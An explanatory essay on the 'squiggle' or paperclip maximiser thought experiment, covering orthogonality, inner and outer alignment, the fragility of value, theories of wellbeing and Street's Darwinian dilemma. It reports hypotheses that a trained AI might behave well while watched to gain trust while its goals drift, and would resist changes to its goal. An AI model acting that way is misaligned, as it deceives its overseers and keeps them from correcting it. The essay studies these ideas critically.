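# Should advanced AI serve only human flourishing? Human values, "molecular squiggles" and what else deserves protection

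## What are "molecular squiggles", and why would an AI make them?

A molecular squiggle is an imaginary object from the debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence. It stands for anything that an AI might want in unlimited numbers and that nobody else has reason to care about, such as a tiny twist of atoms with no use or beauty, copied until the free matter runs out. An AI that pursued such objects above everything else would be a "squiggle maximiser". Older texts call it a "paperclip maximiser", and for most purposes the two names refer to the same thought experiment.

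Writers on AI risk use the image of molecular squiggles to argue that people should give human values to any superintelligence they build, meaning a mind that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Without those values, they argue, it would probably fill the universe with something worthless. There are several objections to this conclusion. Human values may be just as arbitrary as a taste for squiggles, and an AI that held them might protect only humans. To assess these objections, we first need to understand what the squiggle argument is and why anyone would expect a brilliant machine to do something that looks so stupid.

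### Four terms behind the story

*Optimisation* means choosing the actions that push some measure as high as possible. A satnav set to "fastest route" optimises only for minutes saved, so it will send a lorry past a primary school at half past eight to save forty seconds.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives every outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as large as it can. Someone looking for a flat might give three points per room and subtract one point for every ten minutes of commuting. A three-room flat twenty minutes from work scores 9 − 2 = 7, and a four-room flat an hour away scores 12 − 6 = 6, so the smaller flat ranks higher. Because the rule doesn't include damp, two flats with the same number of rooms and the same commute get equal scores even if one has mould on every wall. A person who followed the rule strictly would have no preference between them.

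The paperclip maximiser has a very short utility function. *Paperclip maximizer*, a reference entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, defines it as the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Yudkowsky is an American writer who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, and most of the vocabulary here comes from him or his circle. Ten clips that last a hundred seconds score the same as one that lasts a thousand. Because the agent can't be certain what its actions will lead to, it acts on expected results. Given a choice between 100 clips for certain and an even chance of 300 or none, it takes the gamble, which is worth 150 on average. The story only requires that the agent always prefer, of any two plans it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. It doesn't have to be able to find the best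 possible plan.

A *terminal value* is something wanted for its own sake, not as a means to something else. A man works overtime to buy a train ticket to visit his sister. If he wants to see her simply because he loves her, seeing her is a terminal value, and the overtime, money and ticket are means. The paperclip maximiser's only terminal value is paperclips. It would still do physics, build spacecraft and gather all the energy and matter it could, because doing so would help it make more paperclips. This endangers people, even though the AI isn't hostile to them, because their bodies and farmland are made of atoms it could use.

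The AI would also refuse to change its goal. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, explains that an agent with a top goal X judges every option by how much X will result, and turning itself into an agent that wants Y instead would normally result in less X. He limits the point to agents with a clearly identifiable top goal. Humans have competing drives and ideals and may not have one, which is perhaps why the behaviour seems so alien to us.

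The fourth term, the *orthogonality thesis*, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any terminal value. ("Orthogonal" means at right angles, so that one can move along one axis without moving along the other.) It answers the objection that an AI so clever would see that paperclips are pointless. A gifted chemist, for example, can use much the same chemistry to make painkillers or poisons. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, contrast the thesis with what they see as an unspoken assumption that AI systems become more moral as their performance improves.

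The thesis concerns what is possible, so it gives no probability that an AI will end up with any particular goal. It also allows that the AI may understand ethics perfectly well. Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence could surpass humans at moral reasoning, in so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning, but that its original motives would still be up to its designers. Such an AI could understand kindness fully and go on making paperclips. Moral internalists must disagree, because they hold that nobody can truly recognise an act as right without being moved to do it. Yudkowsky's own statement of the thesis includes the claim that internalism is false. When he asked the economist Bryan Caplan which part of that statement he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" and found the rest too full of jargon to judge. That concession supports much of the squiggle story,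 which only needs some AIs to be clever without being nice.

### From paperclips to squiggles

The earliest known use of the paperclip image is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical future technology. He mentioned in passing a hostile AI consisting only of computing intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. He added that this seems stupid to us only because we judge it with our whole moral make-up.

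Bostrom's paper appeared later the same year and made the example famous. He first remarks that a superintelligence could have a goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and would resist any attempt to change it. Later he describes how a well-meaning team of programmers might create such a superintelligence by making a big mistake in designing its goal system. It would then turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

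It is unclear who thought of it first. Academics write conference papers months before they appear, so a message from March may not predate the writing of a paper from the summer. Bostrom cites two of Yudkowsky's works in the paper but credits nobody for the paperclips. Yudkowsky remembers writing an earlier, fuller message and has offered a reward for finding it, apparently without success. Over the years, the wiki of the web forum LessWrong, where much of this debate takes place, has credited first Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, then Yudkowsky.

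By April 2023 the same wiki entry also had a new name, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, and its editors added a note to explain why. Many readers had thought the story was about an AI that somebody told to make paperclips, but Yudkowsky had since said he meant something else.

On the familiar reading, a company that owns a paperclip factory tells its AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and the AI does. Specialists call this an *outer alignment* failure because the humans gave the AI the wrong goal. Goals that sound more sensible can fail in the same way. The wiki entry gives the example of an AI whose goal is to increase the number of smiles, chosen because smiles usually go with happiness. The AI could succeed by reshaping human faces or by covering the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

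On the reading that Yudkowsky favours, nobody ever mentioned paperclips. The developers aimed at something sensible, such as an assistant that follows orders safely, and the AI came out of training with a different goal, an *inner alignment* failure. The worry rests on how developers make modern AI. They do not write a goal into the program. They run the system on a vast number of tasks, score what it does, and adjust its internal numbers towards whatever scored well. This process rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour as long as the system is weak and its developers are watching. Once it is powerful enough to have new options, those goals lead to different places. The goal it in fact acquired might be some leftover of the training process that no human would recognise as an aim, and the thing that satisfies it best, gram for gram, might happen to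 be a molecule bent like a paperclip. (How far real systems acquire goals in this way is a matter for experiment.)

Some readers doubt that this was the original meaning, and the surviving texts support them. The March 2003 message does not explain how the AI came to want paperclips. Bostrom's paper attributes it to a design error by the programmers, which is closer to the familiar reading, though he never describes anyone asking for paperclips. An earlier message could still turn up that confirms Yudkowsky's memory. Which meaning came first hardly matters for the argument about values, but the difference between the two does, because they call for different remedies. People can address a badly chosen goal by thinking harder about what to ask for. But if training does not reliably install the goal they chose, even a perfect description of human values would not help until somebody learned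 how to instill it in an AI.

### Why the objects are small

The word "molecular" comes from a piece of arithmetic. Suppose that each object scores one point, whatever its size, and that the AI has a fixed amount of matter. The number of points is then the total mass divided by the mass of one object:

points = total mass ÷ mass per object

At one point per object, 1,000 kg of metal yields 1,000 points if each object weighs 1 kg, and a million if each weighs 1 g. If a cluster of a hundred carbon atoms still counts as an object, 1,000 kg of carbon yields about 5 × 10²⁶ points. So the best plan is to make each object as small as it can be while still counting as one. Yudkowsky compares this with thrift. People who like biscuits buy cheap ones, since a biscuit that cost a hundred thousand dollars would use up the money for all the others.

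Whether the AI would make tiny paperclips depends on the scoring rule. An AI scored on the total mass of its paperclips would gain nothing by making them small. Under the rule in Yudkowsky's reference entry, each clip scores for every second it lasts, so durability matters as well as number. A kilogram of metal made into a thousand 1 g clips that each last one year yields 1,000 clip-years. A single 1 kg clip that lasted 2,000 years would yield 2,000, which is more unless the AI could easily rebuild the small ones. Yudkowsky accepts that smallness is only an obvious guess that could be wrong in many ways, and that nothing else depends on it, since the AI could just as well want giant mechanical clocks.

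The AI could also have more than one goal. Suppose it gives two points for a paperclip weighing 1 g and three points for a staple weighing half a gram. Staples score six points per gram and paperclips two, so the AI would use all the metal for staples. If each additional staple were worth slightly less than the one before, it would eventually make both. In either case, it would have no reason to leave any metal for people.

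All this assumes that the AI scores objects one by one. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has sketched an argument for why a very intelligent AI might come to have a goal that works this way. He presents it as his reconstruction of Yudkowsky's thinking and does not claim to endorse it. The argument starts from the idea that intelligence involves compression, since a mind that grasps a pattern can store the pattern instead of all the details. As minds grow more intelligent, they should therefore represent things more simply, including their own goals. Ngo suggests that the simplest goals are those that one can score region by region and add up, without considering how one region affects another. The smaller the regions, the simpler the sum. One can count the squiggles in a space a few atoms across, but such a space has no amount of justice to measure. A goal that covers everything within reach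 is also simpler than one that stops at the walls of a room, because "room" is a human concept with borderline cases. Together, these steps lead to an AI that wants a very large number of very small things, everywhere within its reach.

Training should push against this, because an AI that started making squiggles in the laboratory would score badly. Ngo answers that an AI that understood its situation could behave well for now to win the trust it would need later. Its goals could then keep getting simpler without changing its behavior.

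The weak point in the argument is the step from compression to simple goals. An image-recognition network that reduces a photograph to the fact that it contains a dog has compressed it a great deal, but the network itself is complex, and recognizing a dog depends on how the parts of a large area of the picture relate to one another. A goal built from concepts like that would be about dogs, cities or symphonies. Ngo replied to a critic who raised this objection that the concept of a dog has to include fur, noses and barking, so it was never as compact as it looked. That seems right, but it supports the critic at least as much as Ngo, because it means that a highly capable mind uses richly structured concepts and its goals could refer to them. Another critic pointed out that a mind with plenty of memory has no reason to keep simplifying once doing so makes it worse at its job. Ngo himself calls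 such arguments vague and speculative, and they do more to show that squiggles are conceivable than that they are likely.

### How likely, and how bad?

In an online discussion, Yudkowsky guessed that a misaligned superintelligence would have a 1 in 4 chance of chiefly valuing small molecular squiggles. He said that he had never considered the question before that day, and that the figure could be off by one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. A hundredfold error in the odds would give a range from about 0.3 per cent to about 97 per cent, which rules out very little. The estimate also assumes that a superintelligence exists and is out of control, so it doesn't measure how likely that is. Yudkowsky would not be shocked if some of the AIs in the other three-quarters of cases had goals far more complicated than human ones.

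Someone who thinks this scenario far-fetched is disputing how likely it is, not whether it would be bad. The likelihood depends on how training shapes an AI's goals and on what its makers can detect and correct, so evidence can change the estimate. Whether the AI's success would be bad is a question about value, which no experiment on a neural network will answer. One person may put the chance of a squiggle maximiser at one in a million and still regard its success as about the worst thing that could happen. Another may be sure that AIs will one day want things that we find bizarre, and look forward to it. Yudkowsky's argument is about value. He maintains that a nickel squiggle as large as the solar system would be worth no more than a molecular one, even to someone with the broadest sympathy for strange minds and what they care about.

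## What would be lost if the universe were turned into squiggles?

Squiggles seem obviously worthless, but people can think so for quite different reasons, and which other futures they should dread depends on their reasons. Philosophers have several theories of wellbeing, meaning what makes a life go well for the one who lives it. The squiggle universe is a useful test of these theories because so little is left in it.

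### Four theories of what makes things go well

Hedonists hold that only felt pleasure and pain matter. Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well when they get what they want. Objective list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and beauty, are good for people whether or not they want them. Perfectionists, who are often classed with the list theorists, think a creature's life goes well when it develops its capacities, so a good life for a cat means doing well the things that make it a cat.

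In ordinary life these theories rarely differ on what benefits people. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out in *No Easy Eutopia* that money, education and health help people on all the main theories, and that this is an accident of our present circumstances. A civilisation that could design new kinds of minds might produce beings in permanent bliss who know nothing and have no friends, or beings who have everything they want but feel almost nothing.

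A squiggle is a twist of atoms that feels nothing, knows nothing and has no capacities to develop, so hedonists, list theorists and perfectionists can all agree that it has no welfare. It doesn't want anything either. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *AI Wellbeing* that every major theory makes a being's welfare depend at least partly on its mental life, and squiggles have no mental life.

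However, this universe would also contain the maximiser, which isn't a squiggle. A hedonist only has to ask whether it feels any pleasure. List theorists and perfectionists face a harder question, because Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that an AI system could have knowledge and achievements without being conscious. It can form true beliefs by reliable methods, which is most of what knowledge requires. One of their examples is Voyager, an AI agent that plays the computer game Minecraft. When it works out how to craft a new item, it stores the instructions and builds later skills on earlier ones. If developing its capacities is good for an agent, Voyager seems to be doing well. A squiggle maximiser would know far more physics than any human, and converting a galaxy into squiggles would be an achievement of a sort.

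This gives the squiggle universe a little value, but not much. The maximiser values knowledge only as a means, so it would keep what it needed to make and protect squiggles and turn the rest of its memory into more of them. There would be one expert where there could have been billions of people learning things, and there would be no friendship or art. A list theorist who thinks that an achievement must be worth achieving can deny the squiggle universe even that little value.

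### Does the maximiser's own success count?

Desire theory is harder to apply, because the maximiser gets exactly what it wants on the largest scale possible. On the account of desire that many philosophers regard as standard, wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. An agent that takes planets apart to make squiggles clearly wants squiggles. So if getting what you want is good for you, turning the universe into squiggles is extremely good for the maximiser.

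Many desire theorists reply that only some desires count. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, develops a distinction due to Wayne Sumner and Chris Heathwood. Suppose you leave the last slice of pizza for somebody else, although it looks delicious. You did what you wanted in the sense that you were motivated to do it, which Mogensen calls *behavioural* desire. But you also wanted the pizza, in the sense that you found the prospect of eating it appealing, and Mogensen calls this *attitudinal* desire. Only attitudinal desire seems a plausible ingredient of welfare, since otherwise giving up the pizza would not be a sacrifice. The squiggle story establishes only that the maximiser has behavioural desires, because it specifies which plans the maximiser prefers but not whether the maximiser finds any prospect appealing.

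Mogensen thinks attitudinal desire involves a tendency towards some positive emotion or similar state, and he argues that such states could occur without consciousness. If so, even an unconscious maximiser might have such desires, provided it had something like enthusiasm. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest a looser test, on which a desire is genuine if it arises in the normal way, by reasoning from one's basic goals, rather than through something like drug addiction. The maximiser would easily pass that test. Desire theorists have not agreed on which test is right, and *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* finds that several existing proposals fit our intuitive judgements badly.

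Other philosophers would first ask whether the maximiser is conscious. Lee, in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, argues that consciousness is what makes something capable of being better or worse off. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini disagree. They imagine a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences, then give it a single unchanging experience, a plain white visual field. If satisfying its desires did it no good before, it is hard to see how adding the white field could change that.

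That argument refutes the idea that any experience at all would be enough. It is less effective against the view that the experience must be connected with the good in question, so that the maximiser would have to feel something about its squiggles. Dropping the experience requirement altogether also raises a problem. Mogensen notes that companies arguably have aims of their own, distinct from those of any employee, yet "We do not feel sympathy for Samsung." If wanting things and getting them were enough for welfare, perhaps we should feel sympathy for companies.

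Even if the maximiser's success does count, its utility function doesn't support the claim that it has 10²⁶ satisfied desires, one per squiggle, and so outweighs humanity. Multiplying every score in the function by a million would leave all the maximiser's choices the same, so the scores only rank its options and can't be read as amounts of welfare to compare with ours. If we count minds instead, one maximiser would be satisfied and eight billion people would be thwarted.

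Another problem with treating satisfied desires as something to produce in bulk is that the easiest way to do it would be to build minds that want hydrogen to exist, since the universe is already full of it. Anyone who finds that absurd must think that it matters what the desires are for, or that satisfying the desires of those who exist matters more than creating new ones. Someone who holds either view can accept that if the squiggle maximiser were the only mind anywhere, it might be slightly better for it to succeed than to fail, but neither view is a reason to build one or to let it replace anybody.

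### "Value is Fragile"

The squiggle maximiser cares about nothing that people care about. One might hope that an AI with nearly all our values would produce a nearly ideal world. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that this hope is mistaken. His thesis is that any future not shaped by a "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" will contain almost nothing of worth. (Metamorals are the standards by which people revise their morals.)

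Yudkowsky starts with an imaginary critic who accuses him of bigotry and asks why a galaxy full of agents unlike us, absorbed in their own goals, shouldn't be perfectly fine. He answers that he has no problem with a civilisation "vastly unlike our own", full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to share and whose life stories he could never understand. He thinks that is what we get if things go *right*, but he denies that it will come about if nobody steers towards it.

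Yudkowsky then removes human values one at a time. The first mind he describes has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. The second wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they reflect anything real. It would feel that it had made a great discovery, or found the perfect lover, when it had done neither. The third has every human value except a concern for subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. He says he isn't quite sure this third case is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

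Yudkowsky argues that even a competent AI need not acquire a human taste for variety. It would have to try new things to find better ways of making squiggles, but exploration eventually stops being useful. Someone who has to eat lunch in the same town for a thousand days, and cares only about the quality of the food, should try each of its ten cafés a few times and then go to the best one every day after that. A human would get bored of it long before the thousand days were up, because we want novelty for its own sake, a desire most possible maximisers would not share.

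The last step explains why the loss would be permanent. Good things appear because something that values them works to bring them about. If the values that prefer a rich and surprising universe disappear, nothing is left that would want them back. To improve on human morals one needs some criterion of improvement, and Yudkowsky thinks that this criterion exists only in human brains. (Whether it has any authority beyond them is a separate question.)

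Each example depends on an intuition that some people lack, which limits how much it proves. A strict hedonist has no objection to replaying a perfect hour forever, since the billionth hour feels as good as the first. Even someone who shares Yudkowsky's horror of repetition could say that the hour was worth having once and only the replays add nothing. Yudkowsky claims only that more than one omission could be fatal, not that every omission would be.

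In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, though he calls any such list a fool's errand. He writes that losing any one of them would lose most of the expected value of the future, but that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved only these three. This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of "detailed". If three broad qualities are enough for friendship, many details of human values could vary without disaster.

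### A Disneyland without children

Ordinary competition might also lead to a future with no one to enjoy it, even without squiggles or an AI with a peculiar goal. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) supposes that people learn to copy their minds onto computers, and that these digital people then begin to outsource parts of their thinking. They no longer need to know arithmetic because a specialist module does their accounts, and they leave their decisions to an executive module that makes better ones. Some keep their full minds, but they are less efficient and lose ground. Eventually the economy may consist of modules that fit together in ways no human mind ever did, and perhaps none of it is conscious.

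The result would be a society richer, cleverer and more intricate than anything on earth today, but in which nobody's welfare was at stake. Bostrom later called it a Disneyland without children. He objects that the machines in it would have no experiences. He wouldn't object to them just for being machines, since he sees no fundamental moral difference between neurons and silicon. In a second scenario the workers remain conscious, but competition leaves them time only for drab, repetitive labour.

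Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome. He is questioning the comfortable belief that evolution will keep producing things as splendid as it has so far. He also considers the hopeful reply that play and consciousness might survive as signals of quality. Animals and people do many things that look useless, such as growing a peacock's tail or writing poetry, perhaps because a display that takes a lot of effort is hard to fake and so is good evidence of real quality. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve play and consciousness, because advanced minds could have an auditor inspect them directly, which would take less effort than writing poetry.

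The dispute about consciousness matters far more here than it did for squiggles. A squiggle universe contains at most one agent whose knowledge and satisfied desires might count, while Bostrom's society could contain trillions, all pursuing projects and learning things. Many of these agents may be doing well if Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right that welfare doesn't require consciousness, but if Lee is right that it does, their society contains no more welfare than the squiggles do.

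### What happens when one good goes missing

A small calculation shows what the fragility argument depends on. Suppose a future has 90 units of resources to divide among three goods, say happiness, freedom and art, and an even split of 30/30/30 would be best. The builders of an AI forget to include art in its goals. The AI splits the resources 45/45/0, because any unit given to art would leave less for happiness and freedom.

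How bad this is depends on how the goods combine. If the value of the future is their product, it falls from 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 to 45 × 45 × 0 = 0. If each good contributes separately with diminishing returns, so that value is the sum of the three square roots, it falls from 16.4 to 13.4, and 82 per cent of the value remains. If the goods are perfect substitutes, value is the total number of units, which stays at 90, so nothing is lost.

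| Split of the 90 units | Product | Sum of square roots | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 30 / 30 | 27,000 | 16.4 | 90 |
| 44.5 / 44.5 / 1 | 1,980 | 14.3 | 90 |
| 45 / 45 / 0 | 0 | 13.4 | 90 |
| 90 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 9.5 | 90 |

The second row shows why hard optimisation makes matters worse. An AI that scores the product of happiness and freedom gets 1,980 points if it leaves one unit for art and 2,025 if it takes that unit too. An AI that optimised less hard might forgo this gain of about 2 per cent. A hard optimiser takes the last unit, which reduces the total value to zero under the product rule.

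So value is fragile to the extent that its components can't stand in for one another. We can test a component by imagining a world with plenty of everything else but none of it, and asking whether that world is better than nothing. A happy and free world without art surely is, so art doesn't behave like a factor in a product. Consciousness may well behave like one, because for many people no amount of discovery or wealth would make up for its absence. Human values may therefore include a few components that multiply everything else and many that only add to it. That would fit Yudkowsky's remark that losing a single component would destroy all value in some cases but not in others.

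Squiggles supply none of the three goods, so they score zero under every rule, whether the product, the square roots or the plain sum. The fragility of value matters when an AI's goals are nearly right, but a person can reject the idea completely and still think that a squiggle maximiser would be a disaster.

### Is a near-best future a narrow target?

Moorhouse and MacAskill make a more cautious and more quantitative version of the fragility argument. They score futures on a scale where extinction is 0, the best future humanity could realistically achieve is 1, and anything above 0.5 is "mostly great". They place a future on this scale by comparing it with a gamble. If you would rather have that future for certain than toss a coin between the best future and extinction, it scores above 0.5 for you.

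Their test case is a future they call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people live very happy and free lives, science advances safely, war is over, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. Most people would surely call this mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it could still fall far short, because of mistakes its inhabitants might never notice. They might mistreat digital minds, have the wrong theory of wellbeing, or settle one solar system instead of filling galaxies with flourishing lives.

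They model this by treating value as a product of several factors. The document version of the essay, published by their research organisation, Forethought, uses five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures score below 0.034, and even a future better than 99.9 per cent of the others scores only 0.48.

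Both assumptions behind these figures are open to doubt. The factors may not be independent, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well may also be more likely to get its other decisions right. They also may not multiply. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with one flaw to a life that goes well in every way except for chronic pain, and suggest that such a life might be closer in wellbeing to a typical life than to the best lives. That seems right, but a typical life is worth much more than nothing. By the square-root rule, a future that lost one of the three goods would keep 82 per cent of its value and one that lost two would keep 58 per cent, so both would still be mostly great.

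Their other main argument is about scale, and the square-root rule does not answer it. They estimate that future civilisation could reach 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to the resources used well, a paradise that filled the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. If value grows only with the square root of those resources, the share is still only about seven millionths.

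One can escape this conclusion only by holding that value has a ceiling, so that beyond a certain point more galaxies hardly matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that most views of this kind are demanding in some other way. Suppose that good things and bad things have separate, equally high ceilings, and that a common-sense utopia around one star gets more than halfway to the ceiling for good. Then one star system full of misery gets more than halfway to the ceiling for bad, and a civilisation that filled every other star system with joy would still achieve less than half the maximum value. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling avoids this problem. But it also implies that adding one pleasant solar system to a million galaxies of misery, balanced by a million galaxies of joy, makes the whole mostly great, which is hard to believe.

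Critics can instead reject the gamble. If common-sense utopia scores less than 0.5, one ought to give it up for a coin toss between something better and the death of everyone, which few people would accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill define these scores by such choices, so a person who still refuses after careful thought simply has more relaxed values. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that accepting the toss seems bizarre, but reply that we have poor intuitions about scale and tend to mistake the next attainable improvement for the best possible future. People who are unsure can also end up in between. One of the pair's examples gives equal weight to three moral views, which score common-sense utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is 0.53, just above 0.5, although they doubt that this is the right way to average.

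Even a narrow target can be likely to be hit, since people may aim at it or reach it through bargains between those who want different things. Missing it also doesn't have to mean a universe of squiggles. Yudkowsky claims that without our values we get almost nothing, while Moorhouse and MacAskill claim that we might get something wonderful that is still a small fraction of what we could have had. One can accept their claim and doubt his.

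### Squiggles or an empty universe?

If squiggles are worth nothing, a universe full of them should be exactly as good as an empty one. Both score 0 on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, where 0 represents extinction, defined as the end of humanity with no morally valuable successor. The maximiser's own satisfaction might raise the squiggle universe's score very slightly, and suffering might lower it if the maximiser used minds capable of suffering as workers.

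The larger difference between a squiggle maximiser and a pandemic that killed every human being is how much other life each would destroy or prevent. Elephants and crows would survive the pandemic, and the earth would have hundreds of millions of years in which another thinking species might evolve. A squiggle maximiser would use the elephants and crows as material, and then the earth. It would go on to other stars, where living beings may already exist or might have arisen later. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it very likely that the universe contains a vast number of alien civilisations, though many of them may be too far away for anything from earth to reach.

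Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that another civilisation would otherwise have settled the region the maximiser takes, and that its future would have been half as good as a good human one. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent of the value of a good human future, on top of the loss of humanity. Both figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The value of the other civilisation's future could even be negative. Someone who believes that most animal or alien lives contain more misery than happiness would have to conclude that the squiggles were better than that future.

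For anyone who expects those lives to be worth living on the whole, squiggles are worse than human extinction alone, and the loss is greater the better those lives would be. The choice between squiggles and bare rock would hardly matter only if the universe were certain to stay lifeless for ever, and even then some environmentalists would prefer the rock.

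## Is preferring human values to squiggles just as arbitrary?

People judge the squiggle universe by human standards, and by those standards it is worthless. A squiggle maximiser would judge a happy city by the number of squiggles in it and find the city just as worthless. It is tempting to conclude that the two verdicts are on a par. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Human values came from a contingent process, one that could have gone differently and produced other values.
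2. The maximiser's values also came from a contingent process.
3. No neutral standard, meaning one that doesn't already take a side, ranks human values above the maximiser's.
4. When two sets of values have contingent origins and no neutral standard ranks them, preferring one set is only a preference, no better justified than the opposite one.

It follows that favouring human values over squiggles is only a preference, like a football fan's for her own team. Someone who accepts this parity argument can still fight the maximiser, but can't claim that the universe would be worse if the maximiser won.

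### Do contingent origins matter?

The evidence for premise 1 is good. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the American philosopher Sharon Street (2006) lists judgements that people make across times and cultures, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that we should return a kindness. The opposite judgements are conceivable, but an animal that took danger as a reason to go ahead would have walked off a cliff, and one that attacked its own young would have left no descendants. Street suggests that if we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they had to kill other men's babies, and women might not hold it against them. She thinks natural selection shaped our basic inclinations, which culture and reflection then reworked, and she admits that the evolutionary details are speculative.

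Human values are contingent and could have been very different, but not just any values could have emerged. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) points out that a social species with no rule against killing members of one's own group is likely to go extinct. Humans probably could not have ended up loving squiggles instead.

Premise 2 is part of the squiggle story, in which training leaves the AI with a goal that nobody chose. So both premises about origins are roughly true, but they prove little by themselves. Human eyes also came from natural selection, yet people who see a fire usually have good reason to believe it is there. Street explains that ancestors who couldn't detect real fires got burnt, so real fires are part of the best explanation of how we came to see them. The dispute is over whether anything similar holds for values. Moral realists say that an independent standard exists,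 so they reject premise 3. Constructivists accept premise 3 but reject premise 4, because they think a preference can be fully justified without a neutral standard.

### The realist reply

Moral realists, such as the British philosopher Derek Parfit, hold that some things matter regardless of what anyone wants. Parfit's standard example was agony. *Does Anything Matter*, a short account of his view, compares moral knowledge with arithmetic. Just as we can grasp that 1 + 1 = 2, we can see that each of us has a reason to avoid agony next year, even if we don't care about it today.

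Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose an operation without anaesthetic on Tuesday over a pinprick on Monday. He knows how much the operation will hurt, and the choice fits his desires. If he has still made a mistake, as most people think, then some reasons do not come from desires.

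Street has defended this man. Suppose he starts to dread the surgeon the moment Tuesday arrives. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a philosophy blog post, Street then sees the man's earlier and later stages as effectively at war, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday one suffer. He then seems less like someone who is blind to a reason and more like someone who is cruel to a stranger. This defence doesn't help the maximiser much, though, since people would accuse it of cruelty to strangers.

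On the realist view, a squiggle maximiser could know all of physics and psychology and still miss that a woman's agony is a reason not to take her apart. It would be mistaken about what there is reason to do, and squiggles would not be worth having just because it wanted them.

This doesn't make human values the standard. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who contributed to *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016), a book of responses to Parfit, are realists and utilitarians. They hold that one being's good counts as much as the equal good of any other. They can condemn the squiggle universe, but also much of what people value, such as favouring their own group. If they are right, someone who ignores strangers' pain makes the same kind of mistake as the maximiser, on a smaller scale.

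### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street's own argument against realism is the strongest challenge to this reply. She asks realists how the evolutionary pressures that shaped our values relate to the independent truths about value.

If there is no relation, our values match the truth only by luck, as if we had set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat. A realist may answer that people can correct their course by reflecting. Street replies that we can only test a value judgement against other value judgements. Someone who asks whether it is fair to favour her own family has to use her sense of fairness, which came from the same source as the favouritism and is just as suspect.

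Another possibility is that evolution favoured ancestors who could perceive the truth about value. Parfit suggested to Street that natural selection might have given us our ability to respond to reasons, just as it gave cheetahs their speed. Street argues that, as a scientific hypothesis, this is worse than a simpler one. People who felt that they should return favours did so, received more help as a result, and left more descendants. This explanation works whether or not the feeling was correct. Biologically, the feeling works like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove. The simpler hypothesis also explains the widespread tendency to treat outsiders worse. A realist who thinks that outsiders deserve equal treatment can't explain that tendency as the perception of a truth.

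Realists have answered in several ways. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) defends the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts and argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's "relaxed" realism does not rely on such tracking, so it escapes the dilemma as Street stated it but faces another version.

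A Harvard course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), sets out another common response to Street's argument, which is that if it refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. Whether a fossil is a reason to believe that dinosaurs existed would then depend on our attitudes, which many philosophers find absurd. Street accepts at least part of this conclusion, since she thinks the dilemma probably does extend to reasons for belief.

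De Lazari-Radek and Singer look for a moral judgement that evolution can't explain. Natural selection easily explains a mother's love of her child, but the judgement that a stranger's pain matters as much as her child's would seem to reduce the number of her descendants. They conclude that this judgement is more likely to come from reason. Street can reply that people reach it by extending judgements they already hold. A man thinks that his own pain is bad, notices that nothing sets it apart from a stranger's, and concludes that the stranger's is bad too. He uses reason to get there, but he starts from a belief about his own pain that evolution would have led him to hold.

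So much depends on pain, and Street has an argument about that too. After surgery or medication, some patients report feeling the same sensation as before but no longer minding it. A hypothetical drug could go further and make a patient enjoy it. If the sensation is still pain, it is hard to believe that he has a reason to get rid of it for its own sake. If it has stopped being pain because he no longer minds it, then the badness of pain depends on the person's attitude to it. Either way, Street says, pain isn't bad independently of all attitudes.

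This seems right, but it is a concession to the realist. A pain is bad because of the sufferer's own attitude to it, so a woman whom the maximiser is taking apart has a reason to want it to stop, whatever the maximiser wants. Realists and their opponents still disagree about whether the maximiser has any reason to care.

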